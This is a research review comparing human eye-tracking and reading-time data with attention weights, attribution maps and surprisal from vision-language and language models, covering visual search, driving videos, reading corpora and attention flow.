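A stronger design compares two goals on the same image. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, used 4,887 scenes with existing eye-tracking recordings from two groups of ten people. One group searched each scene for an object, such as a bottle or a sink, and the other viewed it for five seconds to prepare for a memory test. Zhang gave two models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, similar instructions and asked which locations they would examine. Each model answered 20 times per scene and instruction, and Zhang turned the first five points of every answer into a map.

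If the models respond to the goal as people do, their search maps should match the searchers' maps better than the free viewers' maps, and their memory maps should match the free viewers' maps better. When the object was in the scene, Qwen's search map correlated with the searchers' map at 0.73 and with the free viewers' map at 0.15. This result is partly trivial, because the prompt told the model to point at the object if it was visible, and people look at it too.

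The 2,413 scenes without the object are more informative, because a model has to work out where the object would plausibly be, such as a bottle on a table. Zhang also built maps from the attention weights on the image, taken from either the object's name or the word "remember". The table shows the Pearson correlations for these scenes.

| Model map | Search prompt, searchers | Search prompt, free viewers | Memory prompt, free viewers | Memory prompt, searchers |
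|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, named points | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Gemma, named points | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, attention weights | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma, attention weights | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 | -0.01 |

Every row shows the expected pattern, but the attention weights matched people less well than the named points did. For Qwen's search prompt, the difference between the matching group and the other group shrank from 0.26 to 0.06. Zhang had chosen the layers using 54 separate scenes and, for the search prompt, picked the band that agreed best with human fixations, so the scores have the same limitation as those from Christian and colleagues' best heads.

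Zhang also subtracted each memory map from the search map for the same scene, for models and people alike, and correlated the differences. When the target object was absent, the correlation averaged 0.31 for Qwen and was positive in 92 per cent of scenes. For Gemma, the figures were 0.25 and 87 per cent. The models therefore shifted their points in roughly the same direction as people when the goal changed. The gaze studies on VQA lacked this kind of control, and a map that highlights the same prominent objects whatever the instruction could not produce such a correlation.

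A general shift between centre and edge may still account for some of the agreement in scenes without the object. The models showed a centre bias under the memory prompt but not under the search prompt, and people's fixations were somewhat further from the centre during search than during free viewing. A partial correlation that controls for each group's average map would test this.

The scores have no human ceiling, but they can be compared with those of two models that other researchers trained on human gaze. In scenes without the object, DeepGaze II, which was trained on free viewing, correlated with the searchers' gaze at 0.30. A network trained on fixations from these same recordings reached 0.54. Qwen, which has no known training on gaze, falls between them at 0.45.

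Agreement on location did not extend to the order of fixations. Zhang compared the order of the five points with that of people's first five fixations, then shuffled the points to see how much of the similarity came from location alone. In search, the original order was hardly closer to people's than the shuffled one. This is unsurprising because the prompt asked for locations from most to least likely, while a person's next fixation also depends on where they are already looking.

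Qwen also differed from human searchers in that its written reasoning often stated that the object was absent before listing locations where it might have been. Locations produced after the model has reached its answer cannot be a record of the evidence it used. They reflect where people would search, so they are useful for predicting gaze, but they do not explain the model's answer.

### Attribution maps for traffic videos

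In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) compared people's gaze with gradient attribution. Thirty licensed drivers watched two-second clips from 100 traffic videos, half of which ended in an accident, and predicted whether one was about to happen. The researchers made attribution maps for three open models by multiplying each input value by its gradient. Such maps are too sparse and patchy to compare with gaze pixel by pixel, so the researchers ranked seven classes of object, including vehicles, people, road and sky, by the average score in each class. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order.

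The drivers' F1 score, which combines missed accidents and false alarms, rose from 0.46 for the earliest clips to 0.88 for the clips closest to the accident. The score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of two closed models tested only for accuracy, rose from 0.54 to 0.62. At every stage, InternVL-3, the best-scoring open model, matched human gaze less closely than the drivers matched one another.

Seven classes allow only a crude comparison. Tau between two random rankings of seven items averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the value for a single clip means little. A model could also score well by ranking vehicles near the top and the sky near the bottom in every video. Ryu and Wallraven do not report the score of one fixed ranking, which would serve the same purpose as a centre baseline.

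Agreement with human gaze was also a poor guide to accuracy. Ryu and Wallraven compared gaze agreement on clips where a model did well and clips where it did badly, for six combinations of prompting method and video type. The difference was significant for only one combination, which involved normal driving, not accidents. *Seeing What Matters* (2025), an earlier virtual-reality experiment by Ryu, Ju and Wallraven, found that as a simulated crash approached, the models' predictions became more accurate but their agreement with human attention fell.

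### Mistakes in visual search

Psychologists studied attention through behaviour long before cheap eye trackers existed, and the same approach works for models. In *Human-Like Attention?* (2026), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology asked 1,250 people and three small Google models whether a display of 4 to 256 shapes contained a solid yellow square or, in three-dimensional displays, a yellow cube. They recorded errors and, for people, response times, but not gaze or attention weights.

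People and models found a yellow square easily among blue shapes but had trouble when the other shapes shared its colour or form. Across 18 types of display, the models' error rates correlated with people's error rates at 0.82 and with people's response times at 0.91. The same displays were therefore hard for both, but this does not show that people and models search in the same way, because any system that has to tell similar objects apart might find those displays hard.

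The errors suggest that the models don't search as people do. In one condition, the yellow square was hidden among yellow circles and blue squares. A second condition replaced some of these with blue circles. In a display of 128 shapes, this reduces the number of yellow shapes from 65 to 43, so a person who considers only yellow shapes has fewer to check. The second condition was easier for people but harder for the models.

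People also took longer when the square was absent and made fewer errors, presumably because they kept checking. The models couldn't do this because they had to answer immediately with a single digit. On difficult displays, they tended to give the same answer whether or not the target was present. In the hardest three-dimensional condition, they missed up to 79 per cent of the targets but almost never reported one that was absent. People also did better when the target was near the middle of the screen, where their eyes started, but its position made little difference to the models. The study did not include models that reason before answering or that can enlarge parts of an image, and these might behave differently.

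### Removing objects from the picture

Attention weights, named points and error rates do not show which parts of an image a model's answer depends on. *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (Wen, Skaza and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a program that erases one object at a time, fills the gap with plausible background and asks a model to describe the result. The more the description differs from that of the original image, the higher the object's score. One version uses GPT-5.4 for the descriptions.

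Wen and colleagues first compared GPT-5.4 with people who described the same edited images. On 307 photographs, the model and a group of five people agreed on the most important object in 63 per cent of cases. Two groups of five people agreed in 73 per cent, while DeepGaze IIE, a network trained on fixations, picked the same object as people in 46 per cent. This method measures what the descriptions depend on in the same way for the model and for people, which a comparison of heat maps does not.

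The next experiment tested whether people look at the objects that matter to the model's description. In two eye-tracking datasets, people looked at the model's most important object for about as long as they looked at DeepGaze's top choice, although the program was not trained on gaze data. Another test used pairs of photographs that look alike but differ in meaning. Human fixation maps for the two photographs in a pair had a correlation of 0.25. The correlation between the program's two maps was 0.50 when it used GPT-5.4 and 0.55 when it used an open model, compared with 0.95 for DeepGaze.

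Erasing single objects also introduces errors. In a picture of a birthday party with a cake, candles and paper hats, removing any one of them can leave the description unchanged, so all of them get low scores. Removing a table but not the plates on it leaves the plates floating, and that alone may change the description. A model may also mention an erased object because the rest of the scene suggests it.

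The way people see is a plausible explanation for the agreement between gaze and importance. In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model a simulated fovea, so it received a sharp image only around the points it chose to look at. They trained it to choose points that brought its description closer to its description of the fully sharp image. They used the recorded fixations of 20 people to match the blur to human vision, but did not train the system to imitate gaze. It still learned to look at text and at objects being handled about as often as 50 other viewers did, and at people somewhat less often.

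The same system matched people less closely when it was trained to classify scenes or find the smallest object, or when its peripheral vision was much sharper or much blurrier than a person's. DeepGaze still predicted exact fixation locations better. The results suggest that people look where they do partly because they must choose what to see sharply. A standard vision-language model receives the whole image at once, so it does not have to make that choice.

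## Ordinary reading: eye-tracking corpora against attention and gradient scores

Researchers have made similar comparisons for ordinary reading, where people read to understand a text rather than to find one answer. Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021), in *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, tested whether the words readers look at longest are also the ones that matter most to a model. They concluded that gradient scores agree strongly with human reading and that attention weights do not.

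### A detective novel, film reviews and Wikipedia

Hollenstein and Beinborn used two eye-tracking corpora. For GECO, 14 native English speakers read a whole Agatha Christie novel, *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, in paragraphs on a screen. For ZuCo, 30 native speakers read single sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. Both groups read normally and answered multiple-choice questions about the text.

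To get the relative importance of a word, Morger and colleagues averaged reading times over people before dividing by the total for the sentence. Hollenstein and Beinborn divided each reader's times first and averaged afterwards, so a slow reader counts no more than a fast one:

$$r_w=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\frac{t_{kw}}{\sum_v t_{kv}}$$

Here $t_{kw}$ is the time reader $k$ spent on word $w$, and $R$ is the number of readers.

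The models were BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, and two lighter variants, DistilBERT and ALBERT. Many researchers consider BERT an implausible model of human reading because it uses the words on both sides of a gap, while people read from left to right. Hollenstein and Beinborn reply that readers often return to earlier words when they already know what comes next. They calculated gradient scores with the same masking method as Morger and colleagues and took attention weights from the last layer.

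They calculated the rank correlation with reading time for each sentence and averaged over 4,926 sentences from GECO and 924 from ZuCo.

| Compared with relative reading time | GECO | ZuCo |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores, BERT | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Gradient scores, DistilBERT | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Gradient scores, ALBERT | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Last-layer attention, BERT | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Last-layer attention, DistilBERT | 0.06 | 0.03 |
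| Last-layer attention, ALBERT | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Model scores in shuffled order | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Word length | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Word frequency | -0.36 | -0.52 |

Agreement was lower for the novel, possibly because the models received each sentence separately, while the readers knew the story so far. A name such as "Sherlock Holmes" becomes easier for a reader the second time it appears, but not for a model without access to the previous sentence.

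### Word length beats all three models

Shuffling the scores is too weak a control because it removes every pattern in them, including any link with word length. In both corpora, word length matches reading time more closely than the scores from any of the three models do.

BERT's gradient scores themselves correlate with word length at 0.65 in GECO and 0.72 in ZuCo. The partial correlation formula gives a rough estimate of what remains in GECO after removing length:

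$$\frac{0.54-0.65\times0.69}{\sqrt{(1-0.65^2)(1-0.69^2)}}\approx0.17$$

For ZuCo the result is about 0.31. Removing frequency instead of length leaves a much higher correlation, about 0.45 and 0.53. These estimates use averages over sentences, and removing both at once would require the correlation between length and frequency, which Hollenstein and Beinborn do not report. Still, most of the strong correlation could come from both readers and BERT giving long words high values.

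BERT has no direct information about the number of letters in a word, so the link between its importance scores and word length must be indirect. Long words tend to be rare, and they are mostly content words such as nouns and adjectives. Readers and BERT both gave content words more weight than function words such as "the" and "of", and BERT separated the two groups more sharply. Interjections such as "Oh" were an exception to the link with length, because they are short but had the highest importance of any word class.

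### Dutch, German and Russian

Morger and colleagues extended the comparison to Dutch readers of the same novel, German readers of textbook passages and Russian readers of single sentences. They also tested first-layer attention and attention flow. With BERT models trained on one language, both usually agreed with reading time about as well as gradient scores did. The weak result for attention in 2021 therefore applies to last-layer attention rather than to attention in general.

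The best layer also depends on the type of model. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), a study of people reading chatbot responses, found the highest correlations in the first layer for models like BERT. For models that generate text from left to right, such as Llama 2, correlations were mostly highest in the middle and upper layers. A study that fixes one layer in advance can therefore favour one type of model.

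For Russian and for the Dutch and English versions of the novel, the best scores correlated with reading time at about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for German. Morger and colleagues think the texts affect the correlation more than the languages do, since the English and Dutch versions of the novel gave similar results while the two English corpora differed.

They also used regression to predict relative reading time for all the words of a corpus at once. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in relative reading time that each set of predictors explains. The attention values come from the last layer of each language's BERT model.

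| Corpus | Words per sentence | Length and frequency | Attention | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, novel | 1–60 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| English, novel | 1–69 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| English, ZuCo | 1–68 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| German | 5–51 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 5–13 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Last-layer attention appears to explain 59 per cent of the variation in relative reading time for the English novel, although it had almost no correlation with reading time within sentences. Sentence length probably explains the difference. Relative reading times add up to 1 over a sentence, so the average word gets 0.2 in a sentence of five words and 0.02 in a sentence of fifty. Attention weights that add up to 1 over a sentence shrink in the same way. A regression over all sentences therefore counts this shared effect of length as explained variation, even if attention does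 not distinguish the words within a sentence.

The Russian results fit this explanation. The sentences are all similar in length, and attention alone explains only 9 per cent of the variance. Adding attention to word length and frequency raises $R^2$ from 0.49 to 0.52. This small gain is probably a better guide to how much attention contributes than the large gains in the other corpora.

### One reader at a time

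Hollenstein, Beinborn and Morger's group all averaged over readers. In *Every word counts*, Brandl and Hollenstein (2022) instead compared each reader's eye-tracking data separately with first-layer attention in three multilingual models. They used MECO, a corpus in which university students who were native speakers of 13 different languages read short encyclopedic texts in their own language. Most also read texts in English.

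Agreement varied by native language, from 0.27 in English to 0.57 in Greek for multilingual BERT. XLM-R scored about 0.1 higher in most languages, and mT5 scored lower. Brandl and Hollenstein did not control for word length, so some of the difference between languages may reflect how much their words vary in length.

When everyone read English, agreement with multilingual BERT was lowest for native speakers, at 0.26, and ranged from 0.30 to 0.34 for people reading English as a foreign language. Across all readers, agreement fell as vocabulary test scores rose (correlation -0.42). It was also lower for people who skipped more words and higher for those who spent more time on each word. Age and gender made no meaningful difference, although nearly all participants were young students.

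Brandl and Hollenstein conclude that thorough reading resembles first-layer attention more than fast reading does, because thorough reading and first-layer attention both spread over many words. Measurement noise could also explain the difference, since a person who skips many words leaves fewer fixations, which gives chance more influence on the record. The skipped words are all tied at zero, but the ties alone lower the score only slightly. If someone skips 7 words out of 20, a model with an otherwise perfect order could still reach 0.98. Comparing each person with other readers would help separate a different reading style from a noisier recording, but the study does not report this human ceiling.

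Averaging removes much of this noise and can raise a model's score considerably. Suppose a model correlates at $m$ with each reader and any two readers correlate at $c$. If the scores are on a common scale, the model's correlation with the average of $k$ readers is

$$m_k=m\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

This formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for rank correlations. Brandl and Hollenstein found a correlation of 0.26 between multilingual BERT and single readers of the English novel. If we assume that any two of the 14 readers correlate at 0.30, averaging their data would by itself raise the model's correlation to 0.44.

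Averaging gaze data across readers gives a good estimate of what they have in common, but the average depends on who the readers are. Replacing skilled native readers with less proficient learners could raise a model's score even if the model's English had not improved. Researchers who use gaze as a standard therefore need to report the readers' proficiency as well as the human ceiling.

### Adding a model's score to a regression

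Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, usually take the simple causes into account from the start. They predict the reading time of each word from its length, its frequency and its surprisal, which measures how unexpected the word is in context:

$$s_w=-\log_2 P(w\mid\text{preceding words})$$

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. A language model supplies the probability. To test an attention measure $a_w$, researchers add it to the regression:

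$$\log t_w=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{length}_w+\beta_2\,\text{frequency}_w+\beta_3\,s_w+\beta_4\,a_w+\varepsilon_w$$

Here $t_w$ is the reading time and $\varepsilon_w$ the error. Full versions also include the preceding words, because a difficult word often slows people down on the next one. The main result is the gain in log-likelihood, which measures how much more probable the recorded times are when the regression includes $a_w$. Researchers should calculate it on data they did not use for fitting, since almost any extra predictor improves the fit to the original data.

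This design addresses the main weakness of the rank correlations above, because a score that only reflects word length adds nothing to a regression that already accounts for length properly. But the regression above assumes linear effects, so a score can still improve the fit by capturing a nonlinear effect of length or frequency.

### Attention entropy and attention distance

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, tested two such measures. They started from a theory of memory in reading. To understand a verb, for example, a person has to recall its subject, and several similar candidates make this slower. By analogy, a word at which the model's attention spreads over many earlier words might be slow to read. Oh and Schuler measured the spread with normalized attention entropy:

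$$\text{NAE}_i=-\frac{1}{\log_2(i-1)}\sum_{j<i}p_{ij}\log_2p_{ij},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{m<i}A_{im}}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The result is 1 if all earlier tokens have equal weight and 0 if one has all of it. The second measure is the distance between the attention weights at two successive tokens:

$$\text{MD}_i=\sum_{j\le i}|A_{ij}-A_{i-1,j}|$$

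Suppose the third token of a text has attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on the first three tokens, and the fourth has weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the first four. The fourth token has an entropy of 0.92, because its attention to the three earlier tokens is fairly even. The distance between the two tokens' weights is 0.5 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.0.

Oh and Schuler used the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 model and combined all its heads. They also adjusted the attention weights for the length of the value vectors, since GPT-2 often gives a large weight to a special token that contributes almost nothing.

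The reading times came from two datasets. In Natural Stories, 181 people read ten stories one word at a time, pressing a button to see the next word. In the Dundee corpus, ten people read 67 newspaper editorials while an eye tracker recorded them. The table shows how much the predicted reading time rises when a measure increases by one standard deviation, next to the effect of surprisal in the same regression.

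| Reading data | Attention measure | Its effect | Effect of surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, button presses | Entropy | 6.87 ms | 2.56 ms |
| Natural Stories, button presses | Distance | 6.59 ms | 2.82 ms |
| Dundee, eye tracking | Entropy | Not significant | 4.22 ms |
| Dundee, eye tracking | Distance | 1.05 ms | 3.81 ms |

The large effects come from button-press data. With eye tracking, the regression for entropy did not give a usable estimate, and distance had only about a quarter of the effect of surprisal. Entropy and distance are also hard to separate because they correlate at about 0.9. In Natural Stories, adding distance to a regression that already included entropy did not significantly improve the fit.

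Oh and Schuler also added up the attention measures of a word's pieces, which again tends to give split words higher values. Their baseline included a word's length in letters and its frequency, but not its number of pieces. Adding that number would show whether the summing accounts for any of the effect.

Later studies also found an effect of attention entropy. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) reports that it improved predictions of reading time beyond surprisal, raising log-likelihood by 35.2 for an ordinary transformer and by 96.3 for one that builds up the sentence's grammatical structure. In *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026), attention entropy and surprisal each contributed to the prediction.

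These gains link a model's attention to reading effort, but they do not show that people and the model rely on the same words. Attention entropy measures how widely the model's weights spread over earlier words, and reading time measures how long a person stayed on the current word, so neither identifies which earlier word the person relied on. A reader may spend a long time on an unfamiliar surname that is irrelevant to a question about when the event took place. A regression gain therefore cannot justify using reading time as a standard for which words support an answer.

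### Larger models and poorer fit

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested how well surprisal from 17 language models fits human reading times. The models came from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families and had 124 million to 66 billion parameters. In every family, the smallest model gave the best fit to both Natural Stories and Dundee, and the fit declined as the models grew. This weakens the case for surprisal as a safer link between models and readers, which assumes that a model that predicts words better should give more accurate estimates of what people expect.

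Much of the decline came from names, other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model predicts "Presley" with almost complete certainty, so the name's surprisal is very low. People still spend time reading it, so the regression predicts too short a reading time. Because surprisal values are lower overall, the regression also assigns more reading time to each bit of surprisal, and so predicts too long a reading time for some function words, such as conjunctions.

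How well a model's surprisal predicts reading times depends on the amount of training as well as model size. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) reports that most models fit reading times best after about two billion training tokens and get worse after that. Most current models train on far more text.

Memorising the experimental texts, a suspected cause of larger models' worse fit to reading data, can exaggerate the effect but does not cause it. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, trained three models of 28 to 162 million parameters on data that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage. The larger models still fit worse on all five English corpora. When the researchers deliberately trained the models on the passages, fit declined more steeply with model size.

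The finding does not hold for every text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on three eye-tracking corpora. The table shows how much surprisal improved the log-likelihood for total reading time, averaged over the later part of training. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because larger corpora produce larger gains.

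| Chinese corpus | Text | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | Novel | 1216 | 2506 | 2642 |
| HKP | News | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| MECO | Encyclopedic | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The largest model fit best on the novel, GECO-CN, and worst on the encyclopedic texts. Genre may be the reason, but GECO-CN is the only narrative among the three corpora and also differs from the others in other ways. Genre alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the English GECO is also a novel and Oh, Zhu and Schuler found that larger models fit it worse.

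### Why better prediction can fit readers worse

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics of neighbouring words, such as the probability of a word given the previous word (a bigram model) or the previous two (a trigram model). Language models learn such patterns early in training and more complex ones later.

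Their argument depends partly on timing. People usually look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and preparing the next eye movement takes more than 100 milliseconds. So readers decide to leave a word less than half a second after first looking at the previous one, which is probably too soon for the full meaning of the context to influence the decision much.

To test the idea, Michaelov and Levy took checkpoints saved during the training of several model families and measured how well each checkpoint's surprisal correlated with bigram surprisal and with reading time. For the Pythia models and one English corpus, these two correlations were themselves correlated at 0.993 for first-pass reading time. Surprisal tracked reading time best when it was closest to bigram surprisal. But many other properties of a model change during training, and the correlations did not control for word length.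 Word frequency, which surprisal also reflects, could account for some of the correlation with reading time.

The Chinese results show that this cannot be the whole explanation. The largest model moved away from trigram statistics by the same amount on the novel and the news texts, but its fit to total reading time fell from its peak by only 3 per cent on the novel, compared with 24 per cent on the news texts.

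Limited memory is another possible explanation, since a transformer has exact access to all earlier words in its context and people do not. The evidence is mixed. *Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several limits on attention and found that limits that depend on the content of the intervening words fit reading times best. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that fading memory made models better at language but worse at predicting reading times. Underestimating reading times for rare words did not cause the loss, so memorised names do not explain it.

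Agreement with human reading times does not measure how well a model understands language. On several corpora, that agreement can fall as a model learns to predict text better.

### Probabilities from inside the model

The studies of model size took surprisal from the model's last layer. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) also took it from earlier layers, by applying the model's final conversion into word probabilities to each layer's vectors, as if the network ended there. The table shows the average gain in log-likelihood for three depths of the network. These gains are again comparable only within a row.

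| Human data | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, first-pass gaze | 16.49 | 17.41 | 10.44 |
| Natural Stories, button presses | 23.59 | 21.16 | 7.11 |
| Natural Stories, choosing between two words | 1.63 | 8.22 | 31.81 |

Earlier layers predicted gaze and button presses better, while the last layers were best for a slower task in which people chose the next word from two options. Large models fit human data at least as well as small ones when each model's best layer was used. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that the poor results for large models came from looking only at the last layer.

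That comparison somewhat favours large models, because they have more layers to choose from. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues also chose the best layer and measured its fit on the same data. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025), which used models' internal vectors instead of surprisal, still found that larger models predicted reading times worse after a correction for the greater number of values in their vectors.

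Riccio and Maturo tested whether the depth at which a model settles on its prediction for a word helps predict how long people take to read it, beyond what surprisal predicts. They measured this depth by tracking each word's surprisal across layers and averaging the depths at which it changed, with larger changes weighted more. Their baseline included the number of word pieces and surprisal from the best single layer, which they chose without using the test data. Across eight English corpora and ten models, people read words more slowly when the model settled on them late, even if their final surprisal was the same.

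The improvement was very small, at 2.6 units of log-likelihood per 10,000 words, and came mainly from two of the eight corpora. When Riccio and Maturo treated the corpora as a sample of possible reading materials, the estimated average gain fell to 0.7 units per 10,000 words and was no longer significant.

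## Reading for a task: the ZuCo corpus and attention flow

People read differently when they are looking for something. Someone who wants to know where a politician studied can skim a biography until the name of a university appears. Gaze during such a search might indicate the relevant words better than gaze during ordinary reading, where word length and frequency explain much of where people look. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared attention in pretrained language models with the gaze of people reading for a purpose. It used both attention flow and last-layer attention, and tested a psychological model of eye movements as an alternative predictor of gaze.

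### Three ways of reading

The recordings come from the first release of ZuCo, which Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues (2018) describe in *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading*. Twelve native English speakers aged 22 to 54 read 1,107 sentences one at a time, at their own pace, under three conditions.

| | Film reviews | Wikipedia, normal reading | Wikipedia, relation search |
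|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 400 | 300 | 407 |
| Question to the reader | Rate the film, after 47 sentences | Multiple choice, after 68 sentences | Is the relation present? After every sentence |
| Average time per sentence | 5.5 s | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Correct answers | 80% | 88% | 93% |

In the relation search, participants knew what to look for because the sentences came in blocks, one for each relation, such as a person's employer or political affiliation. For example, "Lincoln was the first Republican president" contains a political affiliation. Participants read much faster in this condition and skipped more words.

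Hollenstein and colleagues classify the film-review condition as normal reading, and readers rated a film after only about one sentence in nine. Only the relation search required a decision about every sentence. Brandl and colleagues nonetheless treat the film reviews as a second task, in which readers judge sentiment.

### Attention flow on a small example

Last-layer attention doesn't reflect how earlier layers mix information. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention flow to correct this. The method treats the model as a network of pipes, where each position in each layer is a junction and the attention weights are the pipes' capacities. An input word's score is the largest amount that can flow from it to a chosen position in the last layer. No pipe can carry more than its capacity, and whatever enters a junction along the way must also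 leave it.

A transformer layer also adds its result to the vector that was already at each position, so part of every vector passes straight through. Abnar and Zuidema account for this by averaging the attention weights $W$ over the heads and mixing them with the identity matrix $I$, which links each position only to itself:

$$A=\tfrac12W+\tfrac12I$$

Suppose a two-layer network processes the words "Film never bores", and we want the flow to the last position, "bores". In the first layer, every position gives a weight of 0.2 to "film", 0.6 to "never" and 0.2 to "bores". In the second layer, the last position gives them weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Averaging these second-layer weights with the identity matrix gives capacities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 into the last position.

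With two layers, each route from an input word to the last position passes through one middle junction, and its narrower pipe sets the limit. If $t$ is the last position, the flow from word $j$ is

$$F_j=\sum_k\min\!\left(A^{(1)}_{kj},A^{(2)}_{tk}\right)$$

For instance, the pipe from "never" to the middle junction "bores" has a capacity of 0.3, and the pipe from there to the last position has a capacity of 0.7, so this route can carry at most 0.3.

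| Input word | Last-layer attention | Via "film" | Via "never" | Via "bores" | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| never | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| bores | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Last-layer attention gives "film" twice the weight of "never". Attention flow ranks "never" higher because the first layer had already spread information from "never" to the other positions. In deeper networks, routes share connections, so adding up the smallest capacity on each route doesn't work, and an algorithm has to find the maximum flow.

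The three flows in the example add up to 1.8, although the last position can receive only 1.0 in total. Each score is the most that one word could contribute if no other word used the network. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that words share limited capacity further along the network, so the scores are not shares of a common total.

Attention flow is also computed only from attention weights, and it may not show what a model relied on. Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a small transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank and measured the effect on the prediction. Flow from the last layer correlated with these effects at 0.70, compared with 0.29 for last-layer attention. The advantage nearly disappeared for a DistilBERT model trained to classify the sentiment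 of film reviews, where flow correlated with gradient scores at only 0.14 and last-layer attention at 0.09.

### The competitor: E-Z Reader

Psychologists developed E-Z Reader to explain when and where the eyes move during reading. It assumes that people identify one word at a time, in two stages. According to *New Perspectives on Serialism and Parallelism in Oculomotor Control During Reading*, the first stage checks how familiar the word is, and completing it causes the eyes to prepare to move on. Attention shifts to the next word only after the second stage, when the reader has fully identified the current one. Long words and words far from the point of fixation take longer to identify because the eye sees their letters less sharply.

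Frequency and predictability determine the basic length of the first stage. Unless the reader guesses the word from its context, this is

$$t(L_1)=\alpha_1-\alpha_2\ln(\text{frequency})-\alpha_3\,\text{predictability}$$

The review *Prediction in reading* gives values of 124, 11.1 and 76 milliseconds for the three constants. With these values, a word a thousand times rarer than another needs about 77 milliseconds more for this stage. Brandl and colleagues ran E-Z Reader 1,000 times with its default settings and used a simple five-word language model to estimate predictability. E-Z Reader has no input for the reader's task.

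### Agreement on each task

Brandl and colleagues compared the scores with total reading time, averaged over the 12 readers. They also trained two small networks for each task, a CNN and a network with a single attention layer. For these they used relevance scores, which attribute the output to words by passing it backwards through the network and dividing it among them at each step. The table gives the rank correlation within each sentence, averaged over sentences.

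| Compared with total reading time | Film reviews | Relation search |
|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Word rarity | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| BERT, flow from the last layer | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| BERT, flow from the first layer | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| BERT fine-tuned on the task, flow from the last layer | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa, flow from the last layer | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| T5, flow from the last layer | 0.53 | 0.46 |
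| BERT, last-layer average | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa, last-layer average | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| T5, last-layer average | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Small attention network, attention weights | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Small attention network, relevance scores | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Small CNN, relevance scores | 0.26 | 0.18 |

BERT's attention flow matched human gaze far better than its last-layer average did. It did no better than word frequencies on film reviews and clearly beat them only in the relation search task, where it also had a small but significant lead over E-Z Reader. Brandl and colleagues did not control for word length, which alone matched gaze better than BERT's gradient scores in Hollenstein and Beinborn's study. They did avoid one source of inflated agreement by giving each word the highest score among its subword pieces instead of the sum.

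The results for BERT don't support well their conclusion that researchers need to capture how attention passes through the layers. Flow from the first layer is that layer's average attention mixed with the identity matrix, and it matched gaze as closely as flow through all 12 layers. Most of the advantage over last-layer attention therefore seems to come from the early layers, which agrees with Morger and colleagues' results for first-layer attention. The small attention network also reached 0.61 in the relation search with its plain attention weights.

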